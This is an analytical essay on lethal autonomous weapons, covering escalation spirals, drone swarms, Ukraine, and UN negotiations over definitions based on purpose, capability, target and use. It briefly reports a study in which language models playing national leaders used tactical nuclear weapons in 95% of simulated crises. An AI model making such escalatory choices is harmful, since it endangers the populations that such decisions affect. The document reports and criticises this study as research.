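Elected leaders hesitate to start wars partly because voters blame them for dead soldiers. If machines replace some soldiers, leaders may use force where they would otherwise have negotiated. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND, 2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. Autonomous weapons may make an attack more likely if they improve its chances of success, reduce its economic cost or increase the political benefit of fighting.

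In a much simplified version of such a model, an attack looks worthwhile to a government when p × V is greater than C, where p is its chance of success, V is what it would gain by winning and C is what it would lose by fighting. If V is 100, p is 40% and C is 50, the government does not attack. If autonomous weapons raise p to 50% and cut C to 45, it does. But if the threatened country buys them too and p falls back to 40%, the attack no longer looks worthwhile. The effect therefore depends on who has the weapons and on whether they help attackers more than defenders.

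The best evidence for the argument comes from remotely piloted drones. The United States has used them for hundreds of strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where it was unwilling to send large ground forces. But the drones' pilots were already safe, so autonomy would hardly have changed the political risk. Autonomy would matter more in a large war that needed more pilots than the attacker had.

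The evidence is weaker for large wars. The RAND dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a proposed military intervention, while moral arguments influenced them most. The Russian government has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so fear of casualties does not restrain every government equally.

Losing a machine can also make it easier for a leader to avoid retaliating. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump said he had cancelled a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. On balance, unmanned weapons probably make small strikes more common. But this objection applies to unmanned weapons in general, and a ban on autonomy would remove only a small part of the problem.

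### Machines reacting to machines

In a hypothetical example, two states patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Each state has programmed its drones to return fire immediately. The eastern state has added a rule that if it loses three drones, a missile battery will attack the ship that launched the enemy drones.

1. Sunlight flashes on the water, and a western drone mistakes it for a missile launch and shoots down an eastern drone.
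2. The other eastern drones return fire, and the western ones destroy two more.
3. The eastern battery fires at the western ship and kills twelve sailors.

Forty seconds have passed, and neither president knows about the deadly attack, which nobody ordered. Both now have to decide how to respond.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar spiral and suggests that politicians might program a red line into the drones because it looks tough during a negotiation, and that removing it later would look weak. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue warned that one country might mistake another's automatic defensive response for a deliberate attack, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

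A few minutes can be enough to stop such a mistake. On 9 November 1979, a recorded exercise was mistakenly transmitted outside the headquarters of North American air defence as a real missile attack, and American fighters took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. In the strait, the ship would have been hit long before anyone could make such checks.

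Researchers have no well-documented spiral of this kind to study, so they use wargames, in which people play the leaders or commanders in an imagined crisis. In the best-known one, from 2020, RAND researchers simulated a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. Players signaled their resolve by giving their systems more or less autonomy, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. But the study was exploratory and had no comparison group playing the same crisis with human-controlled weapons, so it cannot show that the crisis would have gone better without autonomy.

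Later games had better controls and gave less alarming results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 game in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security had to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly chose which players would know how much the rival relied on AI. This made no significant difference to how players handled the early crisis or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But after the rival launched large conventional strikes, players who did not know its AI capabilities hit back harder. CSIS had scripted all the rival's moves, so the two sides' machines could not trigger each other. The game also had no group facing a rival without AI.

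In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues asked 214 experts in 48 teams to advise the American president during a simulated standoff with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The president then used a new AI weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed some of the militia. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' advice, whereas China's reaction to the accident did. Of the teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions before the accident, about 65% chose aggressive ones afterwards, compared with 94% of those that had begun aggressively. Every team faced the accident, so the study can't show how much of this the misfire caused, and the sample leaned towards American views.

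Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes from a workshop and scenario exercises that escalation depends on the choice of target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI. By that reasoning, the missile that kills the sailors in the strait would be far more likely to cause escalation than the loss of the drones. RAND researchers concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, partly because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, but leaders can do this only if they learn of a crisis in time.

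Simulations with AI playing national leaders are a poor guide to how autonomous weapons would affect war and security, because they test advice and strategy rather than weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But in the few runs that War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes, AI players avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The article also criticises human wargames for small samples and poor controls. Players in those games usually have time to talk between moves, so the games cannot reproduce a fight that is over in seconds.

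The danger in the strait is therefore credible, but nobody knows how likely it is. Some precautions require so little that they are worth taking regardless. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a wargame about fleets of unmanned craft in the South China Sea. The experts involved concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refused to. Existing rules often do not fit, since some require a lookout, which an unmanned ship cannot keep. The article compares the proposal to careful driving, which makes an accident less likely even when other drivers are reckless. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, said that the United States would probably give up little by following such rules, because it would be likely to program its craft that way anyway.

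Paul Scharre worries about a later stage, when whole armies fight too fast for people to follow. He asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast how anyone would control escalation in such a war, or end it. A ceasefire order would have to reach every weapon already in the air, including those cut off by jamming. A time limit in each weapon would help, because the weapon would stop attacking even if the order never arrived.

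### A few people killing many

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that small anti-personnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with explosives. A salesman in the film claims that a $25 million order could kill half a city. The argument runs:

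1. A pilot normally flies one drone at a time, so killing thousands of people with piloted drones takes many pilots, any of whom may refuse or talk.
2. Autonomous drones need no pilots, so a few people can launch as many as they can afford.
3. The drones can select victims by face or uniform and leave buildings intact.
4. Therefore a small group could commit a massacre that now requires an army.

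Scharre replied that armies were already developing ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He added that terrorists could build crude versions despite a ban, and that a treaty might not cover the film's drones because they were good at telling people apart. Russell and three colleagues answered that mass killing remained a plausible danger and that earlier weapons treaties had worked.

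The cost of a mass drone attack depends heavily on the target's defences. If a drone costs $500 and defences stop nine out of ten, killing 10,000 people takes 100,000 drones and $50 million, as well as a factory, storage and launch sites. A state could afford this, but a terrorist group would struggle to hide the operation. Against an unprotected crowd, 1,000 drones costing $500,000 could kill almost 1,000 people. Russell's argument is strongest for attacks by governments and rich militias, or for a surprise attack on an unprepared city.

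Evidence from Ukraine partly supports both men. Ukrainian factories make millions of small drones a year, so mass production is no longer speculative. But both armies hang nets over roads, and these catch autonomous drones as well as piloted ones. However, nets cannot cover a whole city, and jamming does not stop a drone that needs no radio link. Scharre's point about precise weapons escaping a ban is easy to answer, because a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cover the film's drones however well they recognised faces.

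### Armed groups and police

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups and criminal organisations, as other weapons have. Small drones and cameras are already on sale, and once someone has stolen the targeting software, copying it costs nothing. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from piloted drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican drug gangs have since carried out similar attacks. Autonomy would spare such groups from training pilots and remove the radio signal that can lead soldiers or police to the operator.

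A treaty could reduce criminals' supply of autonomous weapons even though criminals will not obey it. They usually steal, buy or copy weapons that states made. Since the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, the legal trade in mines has almost ended, though armed groups still make their own. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably have a similar result, leaving criminals with fewer and cruder weapons. However, homemade drones would still be deadly, and targeting software is easier to smuggle than mines.

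Another fear is that governments will use autonomous weapons against demonstrators. A government that wants to shoot demonstrators now needs people who will obey the order, and they sometimes refuse, a check that machines would remove. In the known examples of police robots killing people, the robots were remotely controlled, as when police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with an explosive on a bomb-disposal robot. Such cases show that police will improvise with military technology, but not that they are acquiring autonomous weapons. The weapons convention applies to armed conflicts, not riots, so even a strong new protocol would leave policing to human rights law and national legislation.

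### What Ukraine gains

Ukraine is short of soldiers and is fighting a country with several times its population. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, lists advantages that matter to such an army. The weapons can work without a constant radio link, make up for a shortage of troops and, if they are cheap, be treated as expendable. Piloted drones already spare soldiers some of the most dangerous work, but their crews usually operate near the front, and Russia has special units that hunt them. An autonomous drone needs a crew only for the launch. The duty to spare soldiers needless risk is therefore a serious argument for using autonomous weapons here, even where someone else bears more of the risk of error.

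Jamming justifies less autonomy than people often think. A drone can hit a refinery by flying to coordinates that an officer has chosen. Near the front, a pilot can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, or select a target and let the drone guide itself over the final stretch. A person chooses the target in each case, so none of these drones is an autonomous weapon. Autonomy becomes necessary when the target moves and is too far away for a reliable link, as with the supply vehicles that Ukraine's Hornet drones look for behind Russian lines. It is also useful underwater, where radio waves hardly travel.

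The strongest reason for autonomy in defence is speed, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop several missiles. In *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela of West Point argue that a ban would deprive law-abiding states of technology that could decide a future war, while states that refused to join would keep it. This is a strong objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a ban on anti-personnel ones would still allow missile defence. In attack, speed is an advantage only over a slower enemy, and once both sides have it, both have less time to think.

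Autonomy may also help small states by making large forces cheaper. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) discusses this possibility. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*, armies could store robots for years like missiles, so fielding more weapons than an opponent might no longer require spending more overall. But large states can buy these robots too, and the RAND report advises the American military to do so. Russia, which has more money and factories than Ukraine, also mass-produces drones.

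Taiwan is another smaller territory that might benefit. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* describes a two-day wargame in November 2025 about American long-range undersea drones defending the island. The drones were promising for surveillance, clearing mines and attacking ships in narrow passages, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. The organisers judged that they would be useful only in large numbers and alongside other forces, and even then not decisive. The same is probably true of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

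Ukraine's government has supported both autonomous weapons and rules for them. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous drones a logical and inevitable next step. In September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not say what the rules should forbid. Three months earlier he had signed a decree to take Ukraine out of the treaty on anti-personnel mines. These positions are compatible, since a government can want a rule that also binds its enemy while refusing to give up a weapon on its own.

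A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would make it harder for Ukraine to defend itself. Russian infantry often advance in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles, and Ukraine could not send autonomous drones to find and attack them. It could still use piloted drones against them and autonomous ones against vehicles, but it would need more crews.

### What different limits would reach

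An anti-personnel ban would do most about the weapons that Russell fears and least about escalation between states:

| Harm | Effect of a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | What a wider limit would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Swarms that hunt people | Large, if major producers join | Control targeting software and help cities defend themselves |
| Use by armed groups | Moderate, through a smaller supply | Secure stocks and prosecute suppliers |
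| Use by police | None if the ban covers only armed conflict | Apply the ban in peacetime too |
| Machines setting each other off | Small, because most targets are objects | Require human approval for retaliation and set up hotlines |
| Easier wars | Small | Restrict unmanned weapons generally |
| Murder by piloted drone | None | Enforce the existing law |

In the strait, the drones attacked other drones and the missile attacked a ship, so neither side used an anti-personnel weapon. A useful rule would let the drones defend themselves but require a person to approve any attack on a crewed ship or on another state's territory. Under that rule, the incident would have ended with three lost drones and a diplomatic protest. The rule could include an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, which a navy would reasonably want.

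Autonomous weapons that threaten nuclear forces may need stricter limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Many of the weapons states would use to retaliate are on submarines. If a government believed that a rival's autonomous undersea drones could find and destroy its submarines, it would have a reason to fire its missiles early in a crisis. A ban on anti-personnel weapons would not cover these drones, because their targets are vessels. States would have to agree to keep them away from the waters where missile submarines patrol, without revealing exactly where those waters are.

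## Choosing what to ban: purpose, capability, target or use

In its last week of talks, the expert group chose to count as autonomous weapons all those that can find and attack targets alone, not only those designed to do so. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded on 4 September 2026 that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, and that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function affects whether it counts. The transcript is machine-generated, so a drafter should copy the wording from the adopted report and use the transcript only to learn what delegates meant by it.

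A ban on lethal autonomous weapons can depend on what the makers built the weapon for (a purpose test), what it can do (a capability test), what it attacks (a target test), or where, when and how soldiers use it (a use test). The choice matters because the same drone can be banned under one test but allowed under another.

### The dispute over "capable of"

The draft that delegates discussed on 31 August covered weapons that "can" identify, select and engage a target. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to". Its delegate argued that design best reflects a weapon's intended use, which lawyers must know when they review the weapon, and that states had already accepted such wording in the weapons convention's protocols. India also preferred "is designed to" but did not insist on it.

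That afternoon China's delegate proposed a much narrower scope, covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations transcript. He was worried about devices that mark or light up targets and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. This example is weak because lighting up a target is not attacking it. But the Chinese wording would also have excluded every autonomous weapon built to destroy tanks, radars or ships, however many people were inside them.

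China had made a looser version of this proposal that morning. Norway had objected that engineers design most weapons to produce some physical effect, not specifically to kill, and that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". Switzerland feared that attention would move from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for. In den Bosch recalled the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War, which turned out to be extremely good at destroying tanks. He admitted that another of the convention's protocols uses "designed to", but said it was not the protocol he liked best. Ireland noticed that In den Bosch's revised draft, which described components that "operate together to" attack, might bring design intent back by accident, and asked for the word "can".

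Israel's argument deserves more credit than it received. A lawyer reviewing a weapon does ask what its users will normally do with it, and almost any machine can do things its makers never intended. But the group made the better choice for describing the subject under discussion, because states can exempt a harmless weapon later but might never discuss one that the description leaves out.

A related argument about the word "lethal" had gone on for years. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes delegates discussing another version of the definition a year earlier. On 31 August, Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person". Norway objected that nobody would then know whether something was an autonomous weapon until it had fired. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea preferred "with lethal force", which Australia took to mean only that the weapon must be able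 to kill. Panama asked about a civilian who loses a limb but survives. Stop Killer Robots wanted to drop "lethal", arguing that it describes an effect rather than a characteristic of a weapon.

In den Bosch added "with lethal force" to the text that afternoon and said he needed it for consensus. In InfoCom's Greek translation, *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία 128 χωρών* (2026), the adopted definition has "with the use of force", so "lethal" seems to have been removed from that sentence. Under another sentence in the draft, a system still met the definition if an attack wounded people or destroyed objects without killing anyone.

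South Africa proposed that the definition cover systems that can "positively" identify a target, in order to encourage reliability. Norway pointed out that this would have excluded weapons too crude to identify anything positively, which are more dangerous than the ones it covered. A definition should never include a standard of quality, because the worst weapons will fail to meet it and escape the rule.

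States disagreed about how much harm a broad definition could do. Pakistan stressed that the defining paragraph neither prohibits nor permits anything, and France added that the law of war still applies to whatever falls outside it. Norway would have accepted a definition that included the guns that defend ships, since they raise no particular concern about human control. Czechia, however, asked delegates not to cover air defences and similar systems automatically. Its caution is understandable, because negotiators may later attach a ban to a definition that states accepted as harmless.

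The September text is also less purely about capability than In den Bosch's summary suggests, because its exception for targets picked by people depends on the attack rather than the machine. The same drone, capable of searching alone, falls outside the definition when an officer sends it against a particular tank and inside it when he sends it to look for tanks. Such a definition works for a rule about attacks but not for a ban on production, because the manufacturer doesn't know which kind of mission the drone will fly.

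### Three meanings of purpose

Delegates who argued about purpose meant a weapon's design function, the task its engineers had in mind. In ordinary speech, a weapon's purpose is just as often its user's aim, such as defending his own country or conquering another. In the law of war, the word applies to the target. Under Article 52 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object can become a military objective through its "nature, location, purpose or use". Lawyers take "purpose" here to mean the enemy's intended use of the object. If enemy officers plan to move their headquarters into a hotel next week, the hotel may already be a military objective by purpose, even while tourists are still staying there.

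A single attack can involve all of these meanings of "purpose". Suppose an invading army launches a drone that homes in on radar signals and destroys a civilian weather radar that the defenders were about to connect to their air defences. The drone's design function was to destroy radars, the user's aim was conquest, and the radar was a military objective by purpose. If a treaty simply forbade autonomous weapons "for offensive purposes", it would be unclear which of these meanings applied.

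### Defenders and aggressors

The law of war gives no exemption to a country under attack, even if it wants banned weapons only to defend itself. According to the preamble of the 1977 protocol, the rules apply whatever "the causes espoused by or attributed to the Parties to the conflict". The reason is practical, because nearly every government that goes to war claims to be defending something. Russia, for example, invoked the right of self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If a treaty allowed only defenders to use autonomous weapons, both armies would use them.

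The International Court of Justice left a small gap in this principle in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It held that even a state acting in self-defence must obey the law of war. But the judges split seven to seven, and on the president's casting vote, they declined to decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". A government facing defeat could argue that its survival likewise justifies using autonomous weapons. Negotiators can forestall this argument by borrowing wording from the treaties on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, whose parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use those weapons.

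Skerker and colleagues based their objection to autonomous weapons on the moral equality of combatants, a doctrine that revisionist just war theorists reject. The best known revisionist, Jeff McMahan, argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who carry out an unjust invasion lose their right not to be killed, while those who resist it keep theirs. On this view, the invaders may not kill defenders with any weapon. But if it is necessary to kill an invader, he has no complaint if a machine does it instead of a rifleman.

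A just cause would then greatly affect who may kill whom, but have little effect on which weapons are acceptable. Killing a farmer whom the defender's drone mistook for an invader would still wrong him. Killing invaders who have surrendered could also wrong them, since it no longer protects anyone. McMahan thinks that ignorance or coercion can reduce a soldier's liability, but no sensor can distinguish a reluctant conscript from an enthusiastic volunteer. Human soldiers seldom can either, so this is hardly an objection to machines in particular.

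In *The Morality of War and the Law of War* (2008), McMahan argues that the law must treat both sides alike for now, even though morality does not. No impartial court can rule during a war on whose cause is just, and most soldiers believe that theirs is. A revisionist can therefore support a ban that binds everyone, but has to admit that it may cause a just defender to lose a battle, which is also Ukraine's difficulty with such a ban.

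"Defensive" can also describe a weapon's task. Czechia meant it in this sense when it listed air and missile defence and the devices that protect vehicles from incoming missiles. Such weapons can serve an unjust war, since an invading fleet also has guns to defend against missiles. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions still offers a precedent for exempting them, because it does not apply to munitions "designed exclusively for an air defence role", regardless of who started the war.

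A general exemption for defensive weapons would be a mistake. Minefields and automated border guns are defensive, yet both may kill anyone who walks into range. Missile defence is easy to accept because it shoots at missiles rather than people. An exemption should therefore name incoming missiles, shells and unmanned aircraft as the permitted targets, and should not use the word "defensive".

### Definitions in earlier weapons treaties

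The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, because industry needs many of the chemicals that armies have used as poisons. Chlorine, for example, killed soldiers at Ypres but also disinfects drinking water. The treaty covers all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". To guard against false claims about purpose, it also requires the types and quantities of the chemicals to be "consistent with such purposes". This test allows a few tonnes of chlorine at a waterworks but not in artillery shells.

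The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so it covers poisons nobody has invented yet. Its weakness is that the permitted purposes include law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, killing more than 120 hostages. States agreed only in 2021 that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. A treaty that permitted autonomous weapons for "security purposes" would invite similar disputes over what the exception allows.

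**Blinding lasers (1995).** The fourth protocol to the weapons convention bans laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently. That wording is good drafting because a maker cannot escape the ban by adding a second function. The ban does not cover lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they happen to blind somebody. Armies needed those lasers and would not have given them up.

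Proving what a laser was designed for can be easy if its maker wants to sell it. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, with the claim that it could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. Few companies will advertise such a purpose once a treaty prohibits it.

India cited the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons as a warning. The protocol covers munitions "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". White phosphorus burns people terribly, but armies that fire it say they designed the shells to make smoke. American troops used such shells in Fallujah in 2004 to drive insurgents out of cover, and their government could still argue that the shells were not incendiary weapons. India thinks "designed to" would work better than "primarily designed to". That wording would be better because it could cover munitions designed to set fires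 as a secondary function, but the maker's account of the design would still matter a lot.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines them as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A 1996 rule had covered only mines "primarily" designed this way, but the treaty's negotiators removed that word. The definition depends on who sets off the mine. The treaty therefore allows a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier fires it with a switch, but bans it if the victim sets it off with a tripwire.

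The word "designed" still causes disputes. The treaty exempts anti-vehicle mines, and some of these have fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. Some governments count these as anti-personnel mines because of what they do, while others do not because they were designed for use against vehicles. A definition based on capability would have avoided the dispute, though fewer states might have signed the treaty.

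**Cluster munitions (2008).** A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and may explode later when someone picks them up. The treaty bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but exempts any that meet five technical conditions. The munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be "designed to detect and engage a single target object", and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

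Inspectors can check much of this test by counting and weighing submunitions, without judging anyone's intentions. The negotiators were also right to rely on more than claimed failure rates. Makers of the Israeli M85 bomblet, which is designed to destroy itself if it does not explode on impact, cited failure rates of about 1% in tests. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, investigators found that about 10% had failed.

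The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. They meet all five conditions for the exemption. A treaty that disarmament campaigners admire therefore permits a weapon that chooses its own target within the area where it comes down, and permits it partly because of that ability. The treaty's negotiators wanted fewer civilian deaths, and a submunition that looks for a tank is less likely to kill civilians than one that explodes wherever it lands.

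Technical thresholds would be harder to write for autonomous weapons. A treaty could limit a drone's weight, which inspectors could measure, or the number of drones one person may launch, but neither limit would distinguish drones that attack tanks from drones that attack people. A threshold for what the software can do would need constant revision, and engineers would try to design software that stays just below it.

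### The ICRC's two limits

The ICRC asked the expert group in August 2026 to add two provisions. One would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This is evidently modelled on the mine treaty, with two changes. The ban would cover weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a drone built to attack vehicles would become illegal once soldiers reprogrammed it to attack people. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", which includes profiles based on face recognition or body shape. Like the mine treaty, the ban would apply "in all circumstances", even in desperate self-defence.

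Drafters should check this wording for loopholes. In the case of the four surrendering soldiers, the drone's target profile was a person carrying a rifle. The maker could change the profile to a rifle alone and point out that a rifle is a military object, but the drone would still attack the same people. A maker could also take a drone that homes in on radars and retune it to handheld radios held by soldiers. "Otherwise represents" probably covers both cases, but a lawyer could dispute that for years. It would be safer to add any object that a person normally wears or carries.

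Motorcycles are a harder case, and they matter in Ukraine, where Russian infantry often ride them into attacks. A ridden motorcycle is a vehicle, but a camera can hardly recognise it as a target without also recognising the rider. The ICRC's other provision, which limits targets to "military objectives by nature", would exclude ordinary motorcycles.

This limit exists because other targets can stop being targets before the weapon strikes, as in the ICRC's example of a bus that goes back to carrying civilians. A tank normally remains a target. Earlier drafts contained the limit, and the ICRC complained that the group had removed it.

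This provision would hamper an army like Ukraine's more than the other would. The Hornet drones are mostly used against supply vehicles. A purpose-built army lorry is probably a military objective by nature, but a requisitioned delivery van is one only because of its use. Russia could therefore protect much of its transport from autonomous drones by switching to vans. Ukraine could still attack the vans with drones, but an operator would have to look at each van and select it, which is roughly what the limit's supporters want.

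The Holy See asked for a broader ban than the ICRC did. Besides weapons that target human beings, it would ban autonomous weapons whose use "can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". This is stricter than existing law, which permits some expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive. One benefit is that nobody would have to weigh lives against military advantage. But commanders could lawfully do very little with autonomous weapons outside the open sea and empty country.

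### Six weapons and four tests

This comparison uses one version of each test. The purpose test is China's proposal, under which a weapon counts only if its makers designed it primarily to kill people. The capability test covers any weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The target test is the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people. Under the use test, soldiers may not let a weapon choose its targets in places, or for periods, in which they cannot foresee what it will hit. "Yes" means that the rule would cover the weapon.

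| Weapon | Purpose | Capability | Target | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun | No | Yes | No | Only near civilian aircraft |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | No | Yes | No | On long searches or near civilian radars |
| Border sentry gun | Arguable | Yes, if it can fire without approval | Yes | Wherever civilians or deserters might cross |
| Drone whose operator locks the target | No | Only if it can also search alone | No | No |
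| Drone that seeks people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost everywhere |
| Target-recommendation software | No | Only if it can launch attacks without approval | No | No |

A capability test alone would not work as a ban because it would cover the ship-defence gun, which finds, chooses and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Few governments would give up this gun. It can also hit people. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target, though both crew members survived. The target test does not cover the gun, which looks for fast objects rather than people. Only the use test deals with the danger, because it would restrict the gun's use near airliners while letting the navy keep it.

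An anti-radar loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy, circles over an area until a radar switches on and then dives at it. It detects the radar rather than the operators, who may well die in the attack. The tests give conflicting results for this munition for the same reason as for the ship's gun. But the gun protects a ship for a few seconds at a time, whereas the munition may search for hours over land where airports and weather stations also have radars. Its makers can store the signals of military radars in its memory to distinguish them from civilian ones, but its user can still be wrong about who is near a military radar.

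Brazil raised a similar concern in Geneva. A munition that an operator directs at a specific target can loiter for hours or days before it attacks, and by then the situation may have changed. Brazil therefore wanted to exclude such a munition from the definition only if its operators also determined the "time and circumstances of the engagement". This is a good point about use, since the same munition would not raise the concern if it carried only ten minutes of fuel.

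The disagreement about the border sentry gun is mostly about whether its maker describes its purpose honestly. The maker can say that the gun exists to guard a fence and frighten intruders away, and that killing is a last resort. South Korea's Super aEgis II, for example, plays a warning through a loudspeaker. This might be enough to exempt the gun from a ban based on primary purpose. Under the target test, it is clearly an anti-personnel weapon whenever it fires by itself, because a human body triggers it. A use test might allow it in a closed military strip that no civilian enters, although deserters also cross such borders and approach the gun just as attackers do.

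A drone whose operator locks the target is not an autonomous weapon. But suppose the same drone contains software that can search for vehicles after it loses its video link, and the army has switched that function off. Strictly speaking, a capability test would cover the drone because it can act alone. The purpose, target and use tests would not cover it as long as the operator chooses the target. The September definition does not cover it in any attack where the operator has picked the specific target, even if the search software is running.

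All four tests cover the drone that seeks people, though for different reasons and with different reliability. The purpose test would cover it only if its makers admitted what it was for. The use test also has a narrow gap, because a soldier might be able to foresee the results of a thirty-second search of a trench he is watching. The ICRC's ban has no such gap, and people who think these weapons are acceptable under close supervision will see that as a fault.

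Target-recommendation software falls outside the purpose, target and use tests because an officer decides on each attack. Whether it falls outside the capability test depends on what it is connected to. Delegates argued over whether a weapon and its components had to be "functionally integrated". Russia wanted to cover systems whose sensors, command post and weapon are in separate places, while Israel feared that the phrase would extend to outside sources of information. In den Bosch changed the wording to components that "operate together". Australia understood that the aim was not to cover software that only supplies information. But if an army connects the software to a fleet of drones and removes the officer's approval, the combined system can identify, select and attack targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon even though nobody has built a new weapon.

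### Where each test breaks down

A purpose test depends on evidence that the maker controls, since he writes the specification, names the product and briefs the lawyers. A check like the one in the chemical weapons treaty would make it harder for him to mislead them. A small charge that throws out fragments is suited to killing people in the open, while a charge that drives a jet of metal through armour is suited to destroying tanks. If a state has bought 50,000 drones with fragmentation charges and says they are for attacking tanks, the warheads are unsuited to the stated purpose. The images used to train the software are even better evidence, because a drone trained on thousands of images of crouching soldiers was not meant to attack radars.

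This check has limits. Soldiers in Ukraine have used anti-tank charges against single infantrymen, and fragments can also destroy radar antennas. Such evidence can expose a crude lie about a weapon's purpose, but it cannot establish a purpose if the makers never chose one. Many makers will build a drone that attacks whatever the customer selects from a menu.

A capability test has the opposite fault of covering far too much. On 31 August, In den Bosch tried to meet Brazil's concern by excluding a system from the definition of autonomous weapons only if people had determined both its specific target and "the moment of engagement". Britain pointed out that nobody determines the exact moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided munition meets its target. Singapore said the same of missiles and torpedoes. Navies have had torpedoes that home in on the sound of a ship since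 1943, and the added phrase might have classified them as autonomous weapons.

The ability to recognise people is an even poorer sign of a forbidden weapon. Engineers often start by training software on public collections of labelled pictures. One of the most widely used has 80 categories of object, including people, lorries and boats, so software trained on it can detect people even if its developers don't need it to. Driverless cars need the same ability. A ban on armed drones that can detect people would cover almost any with a camera and ordinary software.

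Software also makes it hard to say what a weapon is capable of. The maker of the Super aEgis II told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that customers had asked for a safeguard. An operator now has to enter a password and then authorise the shot. The gun, cameras and mounting are the same, so whoever controls the software could restore the old mode. Upgrades can also add new kinds of target. The American Phalanx gun was first built to defend against missiles and aircraft, and a later version added a sensor that lets crews fire it at small boats, which carry people.

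American firearms law defines machine guns to include any weapon that fires automatically, is designed to, or "can be readily restored" to do so. Negotiators could likewise treat a weapon as autonomous if its owner could enable autonomous attacks without new parts. A government could not then escape the definition by switching the function off for an inspection. But the test would also cover most modern guided drones, including those that soldiers use only under an operator's control, so it would be acceptable for defining autonomous weapons but too broad for deciding which to ban.

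A target test applies to something more definite, the target profile, which is a file that someone has to create and load. Investigators can examine the file to see whether it describes a radar or a human being. But soldiers can replace it in minutes, and an army could keep one profile for inspectors and another for battle. Mines do not have this problem, because nobody can turn an anti-tank mine into an anti-personnel mine by loading a new file. No wording can prevent such a swap, but the ICRC's covers the soldier who loads a forbidden profile as well as the engineer who writes it.

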